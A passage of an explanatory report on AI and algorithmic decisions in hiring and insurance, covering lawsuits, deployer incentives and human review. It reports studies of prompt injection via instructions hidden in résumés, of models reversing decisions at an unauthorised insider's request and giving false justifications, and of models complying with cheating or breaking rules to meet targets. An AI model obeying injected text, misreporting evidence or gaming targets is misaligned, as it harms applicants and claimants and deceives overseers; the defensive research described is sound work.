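### When someone else changes the answer

A model's reasons can also become false when somebody interferes with the decision. In their second study, Roy and colleagues tested whether models would change a hiring result at the request of an employee who had no authority to change the hiring rules. They used 56 résumés, four for each of their 14 jobs. When the instructions contained only the hiring rules, the models complied about 65% of the time. Clear rules about who could change what cut this to about 6%, and marking the employee's text as separate from the company's rules cut it to about 1%.

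A model that refused every change would be useless, because companies sometimes make legitimate exceptions. With both safeguards in place, three of the four models carried out every authorised change.

Instructions that applicants hid in their résumés succeeded about 96% of the time without protection and less than 6% with it, according to the researchers' summary. GPT-OSS-120B stopped obeying them once the system warned it to treat the résumé only as evidence, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept obeying them even when the system also marked all of the applicant's text.

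Roy and colleagues then checked the explanations by comparing 2,191 pairs of assessments, each pair made up of one with an attempt to interfere and one without. In every pair, the model had originally decided against what the attacker wanted.

| | Comparisons | New problem in the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Decision reversed | 93 | 93 |
| Decision unchanged | 2,098 | 8 |

The researchers say that decisions and justifications often diverge, but new problems appeared in only 101 of these comparisons, or just under 5%. The 93 out of 93 result is also nearly true by definition, because the résumé's evidence hadn't changed. A model that reversed its decision therefore had to misreport the applicant's qualifications, contradict them, or rely on permission that nobody had given.

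In one example, an insider's request turned a rejection into an acceptance. The model also changed its assessment of the same résumé from failing the requirements to meeting them, and gave new reasons to match. A recruiter who read only the assessment would see a qualified applicant. In another example, the model marked requirements as unmet although the evidence still showed that the applicant met them. A rejection letter based on that assessment would give a specific, confident and false reason.

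An employer can guard against this by recording exceptions separately, with the name of the person who approved each one, so that a waived requirement doesn't look like one the applicant met. It can also compare a sample of the reasons with the résumés. That comparison, like the one Roy and colleagues made, catches false statements about the file, but would miss a true statement about the nurse's 18 months that left out the effect of her surname.

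### The applicant who built a copy

Chad Markey couldn't test the software he thought had rejected him, so he built his own version. He was studying at an Ivy League medical school and had applied to 82 residency programmes, the hospital posts in which new American doctors train. According to Futurism, which retells a report by WIRED, he had good grades and at least ten published papers, but programmes kept rejecting him. He had also taken three leaves of absence because of ankylosing spondylitis, an autoimmune disease, and his record listed them as "voluntary". An article for employers on Mondaq says instead that he described them as being for "personal reasons".

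Markey suspected Cortex, a screening platform from Thalamus. The company says about 1,500 programmes use Cortex, but five of the 82 programmes told WIRED they didn't. Markey filed a request for his data under New Hampshire's privacy law. He also used AI coding tools to build an imitation of the software from Thalamus's patents, then ran 6,000 invented applicants through it. The imitation strongly favoured medically accurate descriptions of a leave over "personal reasons".

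This is evidence about the imitation, and a patent may describe features that the real product doesn't have or use. Thalamus denied scoring or ranking any applicants that year, and its website promises "No automatic filtering, selection or rejection." The software does interpret parts of an application. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) says that Cortex extracts grades from transcripts, puts them on a common scale and uses AI on personal statements. Thalamus says that a language model helps identify applicants interested in academic careers. Cortex had also displayed some wrong grades, though Thalamus says it corrected them promptly and that faculty found the right ones in the official documents.

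When Markey emailed programmes directly, he received ten offers, presumably of interviews, and he was later due to start in psychiatry at Columbia. Futurism treats this as the decisive evidence against Cortex. The offers suggest that doctors who looked at his application thought he was good. But a personal email from a strong applicant is likely to attract attention however the original application was handled, and a tired doctor with 1,000 files could also have overlooked him.

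After months of work, Markey had a plausible theory but no proof. A hospital that used Cortex could have changed the description of his leave in the real software and compared the results on screen. The applicant has the strongest reason to run that test but doesn't have the software, which the hospital and the vendor do.

### What a company may have to explain

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much a company must tell someone after an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had automatically assessed the customer's finances as too weak. EU data protection law entitles people in that position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough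 for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims that the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. That case concerned scoring software, but this kind of explanation suits language models well. The hospital could change the nurse's 18 months to two years and run her application another 20 times. If she passes every time, it can tell her that six more months would have been enough. Testing five requirements this way takes 100 runs, which software can do unattended.

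The explanation would be true but could be incomplete. It wouldn't show that a different surname would also have got her an interview, unless the hospital tested that too. A paragraph of reasons from the model would be weaker still, because it may not describe how the model reached its decision.

A deployer can make at least part of the explanation reliable if the model only fills in a checklist of requirements and ordinary code rejects anyone the model marks as missing one. The rejection letter can then truthfully tell an engineer that the code rejected the application because the model found no database experience. The letter still doesn't explain why the model found none, but if the résumé does list that experience, the engineer can point to it.

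Two job applicants in the United States, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI in January 2026 to find out what its hiring software reports about them. According to Gizmodo, the software scores applicants from zero to five on how well they match a job. The applicants argue that this score is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law on credit bureaus and background checks. The models in the case are predictive, and the claim doesn't depend on whether any of them is a language model. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* also relies on two California laws.

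If they are right, an employer must give an applicant a copy of the report and a chance to respond before rejecting them because of the score. If it still rejects them, it must send a second notice, as the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) explains. Kistler says PayPal and other employers neither gave her a report nor told her of her right to dispute it, according to HRD's *Lawsuit claims AI recruiter compiled covert files on job candidates*. "They're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues," she said in an interview quoted by National Law Review.

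Eightfold replies that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* agrees that the law doesn't fit. It argues that a company that sells database software doesn't become a credit bureau just because its customers store personal data in it, and that legislators should settle the question. That comparison is weaker if Eightfold adds information the applicant never supplied, which Eightfold denies doing.

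Eightfold has asked the court to dismiss the case, and the claims were still pending in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *Consumer Protection Litigation Hits a 10-Year High and AI Adds New Questions*. Employers who wait for a ruling may not be safe. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* points out that if the scores are consumer reports, employers already owed these notices to everyone they rejected because of a score. Notice duties written specifically for automated decisions, such as those in California's SB 947, don't depend on how this dispute ends.

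A victory for the plaintiffs would help applicants check the facts behind a score, but they might still not learn the cause. The plaintiffs only have to prove that Eightfold produced reports without following the required procedures, not that the software was biased. The second notice must state that the reporting agency didn't make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. That statement makes sense when a manager reads a background check and then decides, but it would be odd if the software had automatically rejected the applicant for scoring 2.9 instead of 3.

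### Are people's reasons any better?

People also give reasons that aren't the real ones, often without knowing it. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess candidates for police chief. Participants rated formal education as more important when the male candidate had it than when the female candidate did. Someone who chose the educated man could sincerely say they chose him for his education.

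Courts can test such reasons. In an American discrimination case, the employer offers a lawful reason, such as poor performance, and the worker then has to prove that it hides the real one. The worker's lawyer can question the manager under oath, read the emails and ask why a colleague with the same record kept his job. This works best on managers who lie or contradict themselves, and less well on those who believe a mistaken explanation, since they may repeat it under oath with complete conviction.

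Questioning a language model is much less useful. If somebody asks it in November why it rejected an applicant in March, it writes a new explanation from whatever documents it is given. But the employer can rerun the March application with one fact changed, and nobody can do that with a manager who has already met the applicant and knows her name. On the narrow question of whether a particular fact changed the result, repeated runs of the same model are better evidence than a manager's testimony.

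This only works if the employer has kept the exact file, instructions and settings, and if the same version of the model is still available. If the vendor retires the model, there may be nothing left to test by the time a case reaches court. An employer that wants to rely on this evidence should keep those records for as long as a rejected applicant can sue, and get the vendor to agree to keep the model available.

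*Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions showing that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI. The employer may still have to answer questions about how it screened applicants.

Rerunning the model also can't show why people chose the rules and records it uses. If a manager added "at least five years of experience" to keep out younger applicants, the model may apply the rule correctly every time, and only the manager's emails or testimony will show why it was there. Similarly, suppose a supervisor writes down every late arrival by one worker but ignores those of his own friends. The model recommends dismissing that worker because the record shows nine late arrivals, and it recommends keeping him when someone removes them. The model's stated reason is faithful,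 but the dismissal is still unfair, and the company will find that out only if somebody questions the supervisor.

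## Whose interests does the model serve?

An employer or insurer that uses a language model writes the model's instructions and decides how strict it will be. The applicant or claimant has no say in either and usually can't see them. This matters because routine choices in setting up such a system can shift a lot of money from customers to the insurer, even if no one at the company intends to cheat them.

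### How the deployer's interest gets into the system

The most obvious way for a company to make a model serve its interests is through the instructions it gives the model. Suppose a claim file doesn't say when a pipe burst. The insurer can tell the model to approve the claim anyway, to ask the customer for the date, or to deny the claim for lack of evidence. The insurer could defend any of these instructions, but under the third the customer gets nothing unless they appeal.

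The threshold for denying a claim is less visible. If the model scores each claim by how likely it is to be valid, somebody has to choose the score below which the software denies it, and no choice is neutral between the insurer and the claimant.

A company may also tune a model by training it further on the company's past cases, as Mo and colleagues did with warranty claims. If adjusters decided those cases under orders to keep payments down, a model trained on their decisions will tend to do the same, even after people have forgotten the orders. A careful company might leave out denials that were reversed on appeal, but its examples would still include every wrongful denial that nobody appealed.

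Finally, the company has to choose a measure of whether the system works, and people will adjust everything else to improve that measure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small language models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The experiment didn't involve insurance, but an insurer that tunes a model to reduce payouts could also make it more deceptive without intending to.

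### A less accurate setting that saves money

In an invented example, an insurer receives 10,000 claims of $2,000 each, of which 9,000 are valid. It can run its model at either of two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims wrongly denied | 450 (5%) | 900 (10%) |
| Invalid claims wrongly paid | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Total errors | 650 | 1,000 |
| Total paid | $17.5 million | $16.4 million |

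Setting B makes 350 more mistakes and saves $1.1 million. Only $200,000 of that comes from stopping invalid claims. The other $900,000 is money the insurer owes but does not pay to 450 more customers. A manager could truthfully report that the new setting had halved improper payments, and might not be asked about the unpaid valid claims.

Appeals reduce the saving. Suppose a share *a* of the wrongly refused customers appeal, all of them win, and each appeal costs the insurer $500 to handle. Setting B then saves

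$1,100,000 − 450 × *a* × ($2,000 + $500)

If 11.5% appeal, the rate for Medicare Advantage denials, the insurer still saves about $971,000. Setting B stays cheaper until about 98% appeal.

Without appeals, the saving would disappear only if each of the 450 extra wrongful refusals cost the insurer about $2,444 in some other way, such as fines or lost customers. If a regulator found only one in ten of them, the fine for each one it found would have to be about $24,400. An insurer that wants to treat people fairly can choose setting A, but it will pay more than a competitor that chooses B.

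### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-known lawsuit over an insurer's use of such software concerns nH Predict, which is not a language model. It compares a patient with a database of about six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer.

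The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to end coverage, and that it counted on patients being too ill or too poor to appeal, according to Fierce Healthcare's report on the filing, *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*.

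The "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict is the plaintiffs' figure for the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which is very little evidence about the other 9,980 denials. The true error rate could be far below 90%, though it could still be much too high.

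UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on nH Predict. The company says the tool helps families and staff plan for discharge, and helps coordinators choose when to review whether a patient still needs to stay.

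Even by the company's account, the tool may affect who loses coverage. Payment can end at a review, so an estimate that leads to an earlier review can also lead to an earlier denial. How the company treated staff who disagreed with the estimate matters more. HEALTH CARE un-covered says that internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If that reporting is right, the target made the estimate work much like a decision, no matter who signed the denial.

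The court has not tested this yet. In February 2025 a judge threw out most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs want damages partly on the theory that members overpaid for a review they didn't get, according to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

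No court had approved the case as a class action when UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) in September. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, issued in May, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for that approval and scheduled a trial for no earlier than about December 2027. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota then moved one deadline to October and told both sides to propose new dates for others (*Minute Entry*, 2026), so a trial may come later. Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict, and Cigna faces one over doctors' rapid sign-offs.

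### Paying contractors for what they refuse

Medicare's new pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, makes the financial interest unusually easy to see. It covers treatments that the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections in the spine, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies use AI to help review requests for these treatments. Little is known about their software, so it is unclear how much of it uses language models.

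The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says a company can earn a payment for refusing a request that doesn't meet Medicare's rules, but describes no payment for approving a request. CMS starts with the average cost of the treatment in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. The document doesn't give the rate, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the programme's design, says companies can receive up to 20% of the savings. At that rate, a company could earn as much as $200 for refusing a $1,000 treatment.

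CMS has tried to make it unprofitable for companies to refuse every request. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. A company loses the payment if the refusal is later overturned, and can earn only one payment per patient for each treatment. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the company pays for each review. CMS also audits decisions, cuts payments for inaccurate or late ones, and can remove a company from the programme.

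Free resubmission is probably the best of these protections, because resubmitting is much easier for a doctor than appealing. But the company still gains from a wrongful refusal that nobody challenges, unless an audit catches it. The quality adjustment might discourage careless refusals, but the CMS document doesn't give the size of the adjustment.

The first results fit both the hopes for the programme and the fears about it. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. They compared how use of services changed after the launch in the six states and in the rest of the country, so that a nationwide fall in demand wouldn't look like an effect of the programme. Relative to the other states, spinal steroid injections fell by 15% in the first six months and the other targeted treatments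 fell by 19.5%. Use of services that didn't yet need permission showed no clear change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

Neprash said the study couldn't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also doesn't separate treatments that companies refused from those that doctors stopped requesting because of the paperwork. To find out whether patients were better or worse off, researchers would have to follow those who went without care.

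The evidence of delays is better. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reported that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one back injection. CMS ordered Virtix Health, the company in Washington state, to submit a plan for correcting its failure to decide within 72 hours, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). These may be problems of a rushed launch, since CMS announced the programme only about six months before it began.

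Cohere Health says its technology in Texas only automates approvals and never denies care. Yet officials estimated that only 62% of requests there were approved at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Both can be true if the software approves what it can and people refuse some of the rest. A model that can only approve requests doesn't remove the financial interest in refusing them when the people who handle the rest work for a company that earns money from refusals.

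Approving a claim is sometimes more profitable for an insurer than refusing it. Many large American employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. Brewer (2026) reported in *Employers Say United Health Double Dealt With Claims* that several of these employers, including Kraft Heinz, accuse UnitedHealth of approving bogus claims and collecting fees on them. If the allegation is true, UnitedHealth had a reason to overpay claims with employers' money, even though it had a reason to underpay the claims it funded itself.

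### Losing the employee who might refuse

A company that wants to deny valid claims through 500 adjusters has to get 500 people to do it. Some will object or quietly approve the claims anyway, and one may call a reporter. An investigation by the health news site STAT revealed that UnitedHealth had pressured staff to use nH Predict to cut costs. If a model had made the decisions, the company wouldn't have needed to pressure any staff, and fewer people would have known what was going on.

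In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people are more dishonest when a machine acts for them. Participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. When they reported the number themselves, about 95% were honest. In one version, a machine reported it for them, and they set a dial to tell the machine how far to favour profit over accuracy. Only 12% to 16% set it to maximum accuracy.

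The dial let people profit from a lie without telling it or asking for it. An insurer that tells its software to "minimise unnecessary spending" could similarly profit from the denial of valid claims without anyone writing down that they should be denied.

The researchers also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. Participants didn't consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to. But when the instructions called for outright cheating, the human agents usually refused and the models usually complied. Adding warnings to the models' instructions reduced the models' compliance, and the warnings worked best when they explicitly banned cheating on the specific task. In a company, an employee would have to add that warning, even though the company profits from leaving it out.

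The stakes in these experiments were small, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Lying about a die roll is also much more clear-cut than denying a doubtful claim, which an adjuster might do without feeling dishonest. The experiment supports the worry about obedience, but it is weaker evidence of how often an insurer would exploit that obedience.

Newer tests give a model a business target instead of a dishonest order. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li and colleagues (2025) tested agents in 40 simulated jobs where they could hit a performance target by breaking a legal, ethical or safety rule. Some versions ordered the agent to achieve the result, while others only gave it an incentive to. Violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4% across 12 models, with nine between 30% and 50%. If an insurer judges an agent by claims closed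 per hour, the agent might likewise record a phone call it never made.

The safeguards that Roy and colleagues tested against unauthorised changes protect applicants from a rogue recruiter, but they don't help if the company's own rule is unfair. They may even add to the problem by making the model obey the company more reliably.

Human employees are also an imperfect check on bad orders. Many people follow such orders to keep their jobs, and a recruiter who ignores instructions may do it to favour a friend. Replacing staff with a model removes some of their prejudice and some of their conscience, so whether it is an improvement depends on which the staff had more of.

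### What holds a deployer back

Deployers can lose money by being too strict. A hospital that rejects good nurses has to pay agency staff to fill the empty posts, and a company that dismisses a good worker has to train a replacement. An insurer with a reputation for not paying loses customers. In the United States, most health insurers must spend at least 80% or 85% of their premiums on care and improving its quality, or return the difference. This limits how much they can gain from refusing claims.

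These pressures are strongest when the deployer notices the loss. An employer with 1,000 applicants for one job can wrongly refuse 50 good ones and still hire somebody excellent. In the invented insurance example, suppose half of the 450 extra people setting B wrongly refuses leave the insurer, and each would have brought in $300 of future profit. The insurer loses $67,500 but saves $1.1 million. The loss would be much larger if newspapers reported the story, or if a court let thousands of customers sue together.

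A second reply is that software leaves a written record. A manager can tell an adjuster in the corridor to be tougher on back injuries, but has to give a language model that instruction in writing. If the instruction were "if in doubt, deny", a jury could understand it without an expert.

The nH Predict case gives this some support. In *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's goals and expected benefits, on whether the company had designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and on any savings it had projected for this kind of care. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. But the plaintiffs didn't get the source code, the data or the rules behind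 the tool, because the judge wasn't persuaded that these were relevant to the contract claims. The order came more than two years after they filed the suit.

Written instructions are useful evidence only if they contain the unfair choice. If an insurer picks one of two settings because it costs less, the instructions to the model can be identical under both. The evidence would be a number in a configuration file and perhaps an email comparing the two settings. To catch this, a regulator should ask for the error rates at every setting the company tested and the company's reasons for picking one.

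Developers can also train models to refuse. The lowest violation rate Li and colleagues found was 1.3%, which suggests that language models don't inevitably obey under pressure. A model might refuse an instruction to reject applicants over 50 or to invent a reason for a denial.

But a model can refuse an improper order only if it recognises one. Under setting B, it scores one claim at a time, and ordinary code compares each score with the threshold. The model never receives an improper order, and nothing in the file shows that the threshold was chosen to save money. Training a model to refuse therefore protects better against crude instructions than against settings chosen for profit.

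### What the developers' rules require

The two best-known developers have written policies that limit how their customers can automate these decisions. The version of OpenAI's usage policies that took effect in October 2025 prohibits automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, insurance and medicine. A company that let an OpenAI model reject applicants or deny treatment without human review would appear to break that rule. It is less clear whether paying a $60 windscreen claim counts as high-stakes.

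The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 treats résumé screening, hiring decisions and insurance claims as high-risk uses. It requires a qualified professional to review the output before it becomes final, and it requires the deployer to disclose that it uses AI. Anthropic has said these requirements apply to consumer-facing uses and not to dealings between businesses. A patient whose insurer denies a claim looks like a consumer, but it is less clear whether a job applicant counts as one when an employer's internal software processes the résumé.

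Both developers would have trouble enforcing these rules. When a deployer stops using the model for advice and lets it make the decisions, the requests the developer receives may look exactly the same. Developers also earn money from heavy users, so they have some reason not to check too closely. An employer that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers doesn't send requests to a developer at all.

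The people affected by a model's decisions also don't fit easily into the way developers think about whom it should serve. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the model should behave, distinguishes between operators, the businesses that deploy the model, and users, who interact with it. It lists protections for users that operators can't remove. A rejected job applicant is often neither an operator nor a user, since the recruiter uses the model and the applicant appears only in a document. The constitution does ask Claude to care about other people's wellbeing, but that is weaker than acting on their behalf.

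### When applicants and patients have models too

Applicants and patients can also use language models, which cost little. With one, a patient can write an appeal letter in minutes that might once have needed a lawyer. Whether this restores the balance of power with employers and insurers depends largely on whether an independent person will review the result.

In hiring, it mostly doesn't. Applicants compete with each other, so a better-written résumé helps less once everyone has one. Models also make it easy to apply for hundreds of jobs. Take the earlier example of a screener that is 90% accurate, with 100 qualified applicants and 900 unqualified ones. It passes 90 of each. If easy applications triple the number of unqualified people to 2,700, the screener passes 270 of them, and only a quarter of the shortlist is qualified:

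90 / (90 + 270) = 25%

The employer will probably respond by raising the cutoff and so reject more qualified applicants. Good applicants as a group are then worse off, even though each applicant acted sensibly. The employer may also depend more on its own model, since no recruiter can read 2,800 files.

Insurance claims are more promising, because a claimant is usually asking for something the insurer has already agreed to in a contract. Services such as Counterforce Health and Claimable use AI to help patients write appeals. In the invented example, if such tools raised the appeal rate among wrongly refused customers to 50%, setting B's advantage would fall from $1.1 million to about $538,000. It would fall further if a regulator also fined the insurer for each reversal.

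Language models can help patients appeal denied claims, but only if the appeals get a fair reading. An insurer could use a model to reject appeals as well as claims, at almost no cost, and a letter written with one model might then be answered only by another. Patients who already know how to appeal may also be the first to use these tools, which would leave out many of the people who most need them.

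Doctors can contest refusals more easily than patients because they have the medical records and handle many similar requests. In WISeR, which allows unlimited resubmissions, a doctor's office could use a model to find the missing document and resubmit a refused request the same day. Each new review costs the contractor money, so careless refusals would become less profitable.

A doctor's model serves the doctor, who may earn money from the treatment. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which cover wounds, rose by nearly 700% over two years, according to a government inspector's warning reported by CBS News. A model can write an equally persuasive request for a skin substitute whether or not the patient needs it. Either the doctor's software or the insurer's could keep a patient from getting the right treatment.

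A worker facing dismissal probably gains least from having their own model. It can explain the company's disciplinary policy and help write a reply, but it can't obtain the scanner logs or complaints from other staff. The employer's model may have 200 pages about the worker, while the worker's has only the dismissal letter and whatever the worker remembers.

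## Is a human signature enough of a safeguard?

The usual safeguard against direct control by a model is to have a person approve each refusal before it takes effect. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for some version of this in their usage policies, and most employers say they do it. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues of how people screen résumés with AI help, cites a 2024 Resume Builder survey in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review.

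Human approval protects an applicant only if the reviewer would sometimes overrule the model, and people do this less often than one might hope. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without testing it. Hardworking reviewers can have this bias too. If a tool has been right 50 times in a row, checking its next answer feels like a waste of time, even though the reviewer is there to catch the occasional wrong one.

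In a *Lancet* viewpoint from June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call the human in the loop more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection. They write that clinicians often defer to software even when other information conflicts with it, according to extracts from Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*. They blame workload and institutions as well as psychology. Their article is about medical care and reports no new experiment, but Wilson and colleagues ran an experiment on hiring.

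### What biased recommendations did to reviewers

Wilson and colleagues got usable data from 528 people they recruited online in the United States. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three applicants to interview. Two applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Participants could tell this from the applicants' names and the societies they belonged to. These four were equally qualified. The fifth had worked in a different occupation and plainly didn't fit the job. The 16 jobs were either well paid, such as nurse practitioner, or poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

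Each participant did this four times, first without recommendations and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased ones in random order. The researchers simulated the recommendations instead of using a real language model so that they could control the bias, but they based the moderate level on how often three real models favoured White applicants. They also tested the same bias in reverse.

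The table gives the results for well-paid jobs. Participants "favoured" White applicants if they picked two of them and only one of the others.

| Recommendations | How often they favoured White applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Only White applicants | 100% | 90% |
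| Only non-White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no clear preference without the tool, but with it they copied its bias almost exactly when the bias was moderate and resisted only slightly when it was severe. For the poorly paid jobs, they favoured White applicants 85% of the time when the tool recommended only White applicants.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The four good applicants were equally qualified and the tool never recommended the unqualified one, so participants lost nothing in quality by following it. The experiment shows that a recommendation can decide between equal applicants, but not that it can make people pick a weak applicant over a strong one. Still, a name is most likely to change the outcome when the decision is close, so a reviewer who lets the model decide those cases won't remove much of its bias.

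Even an alert reviewer would have had trouble spotting the bias from a single vacancy. A fair tool that picked two of the four good applicants at random would pick two of the same race a third of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation when a tool recommends only White applicants for ten vacancies in a row, but somebody has to look at all ten together to see the pattern. An employer that wants to find this kind of bias should count the model's recommendations by group instead of relying on recruiters to notice it one file at a time.

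To try to reduce the effect, the researchers had some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. These participants were about 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The University of Washington's news release *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes this as a 13% drop in bias. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the test needs more study before it can be considered a remedy.

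Even participants who rated the tool's recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-White applicants. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference. Both results come from exploratory analyses, and the study didn't test professional recruiters as a group. Neutral recommendations did produce even-handed choices. That is a good reason to fix the model, but it weakens the case for relying on a reviewer to correct a biased one.

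### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Participants in the experiment had about a minute for each qualified résumé. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, allegedly spent far less time on each claim they denied.

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), isn't a language model. Its software compares each claim with a list, first drawn up more than a decade ago, of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular diagnoses. It sends mismatches to the company's doctors, who can sign the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

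Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds, but the number of denials also suggests very short reviews. A company scorecard shows that one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she had

40 × 8 × 3,600 / 121,000 ≈ 9.5 seconds

for each claim. Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about these numbers.

The savings seem to have depended on the speed. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than a proper review of each claim would have cost.

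Cigna told ProPublica that it had built the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It gave a fuller defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which both sides of a lawsuit summarised their case. Cigna said there that the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that they could do this efficiently because the coverage policies already reflected the medical evidence. Cigna also points out that the reviews happen after treatment, so a denial leaves the patient with a bill but doesn't stop the care.

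Part of this defence is sound. If a policy covers a test for six diagnoses and the claim lists a seventh, a doctor who reads only the claim has little to add. But in that case the doctor's signature also adds little protection, and Cigna could hardly rely on it as proof of medical judgment.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their main claim for benefits. He let some of them argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly, because its own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, Courthouse News reported. Both sides agreed to dismiss one of the three remaining named plaintiffs in the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to seek approval for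 a class action. The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. It has not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

### The arithmetic of a full queue

A reviewer can run out of time with a much lighter load than Cigna's doctors had. Someone who faces 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day, and never takes a break, has

8 × 3,600 / 1,000 = 28.8 seconds

for each. That is long enough to notice a blank field, but not to read a long claim file or phone a former employer. At ten minutes a file, the same queue would need about 21 reviewers. A company that bought the model to save labour is unlikely to hire them.

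The reviewer could divide the day unevenly. Spending ten seconds on each of 950 files would leave more than six minutes for each of the other 50. According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article from a healthcare technology company, many insurers' reviewers already do something similar. They concentrate on complex cases, check the rest for irregularities and approve the batch. This works only if something reliable picks out the 50. Running every file through the model twice would miss the mistakes it makes both times.

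### Reviews that might catch more

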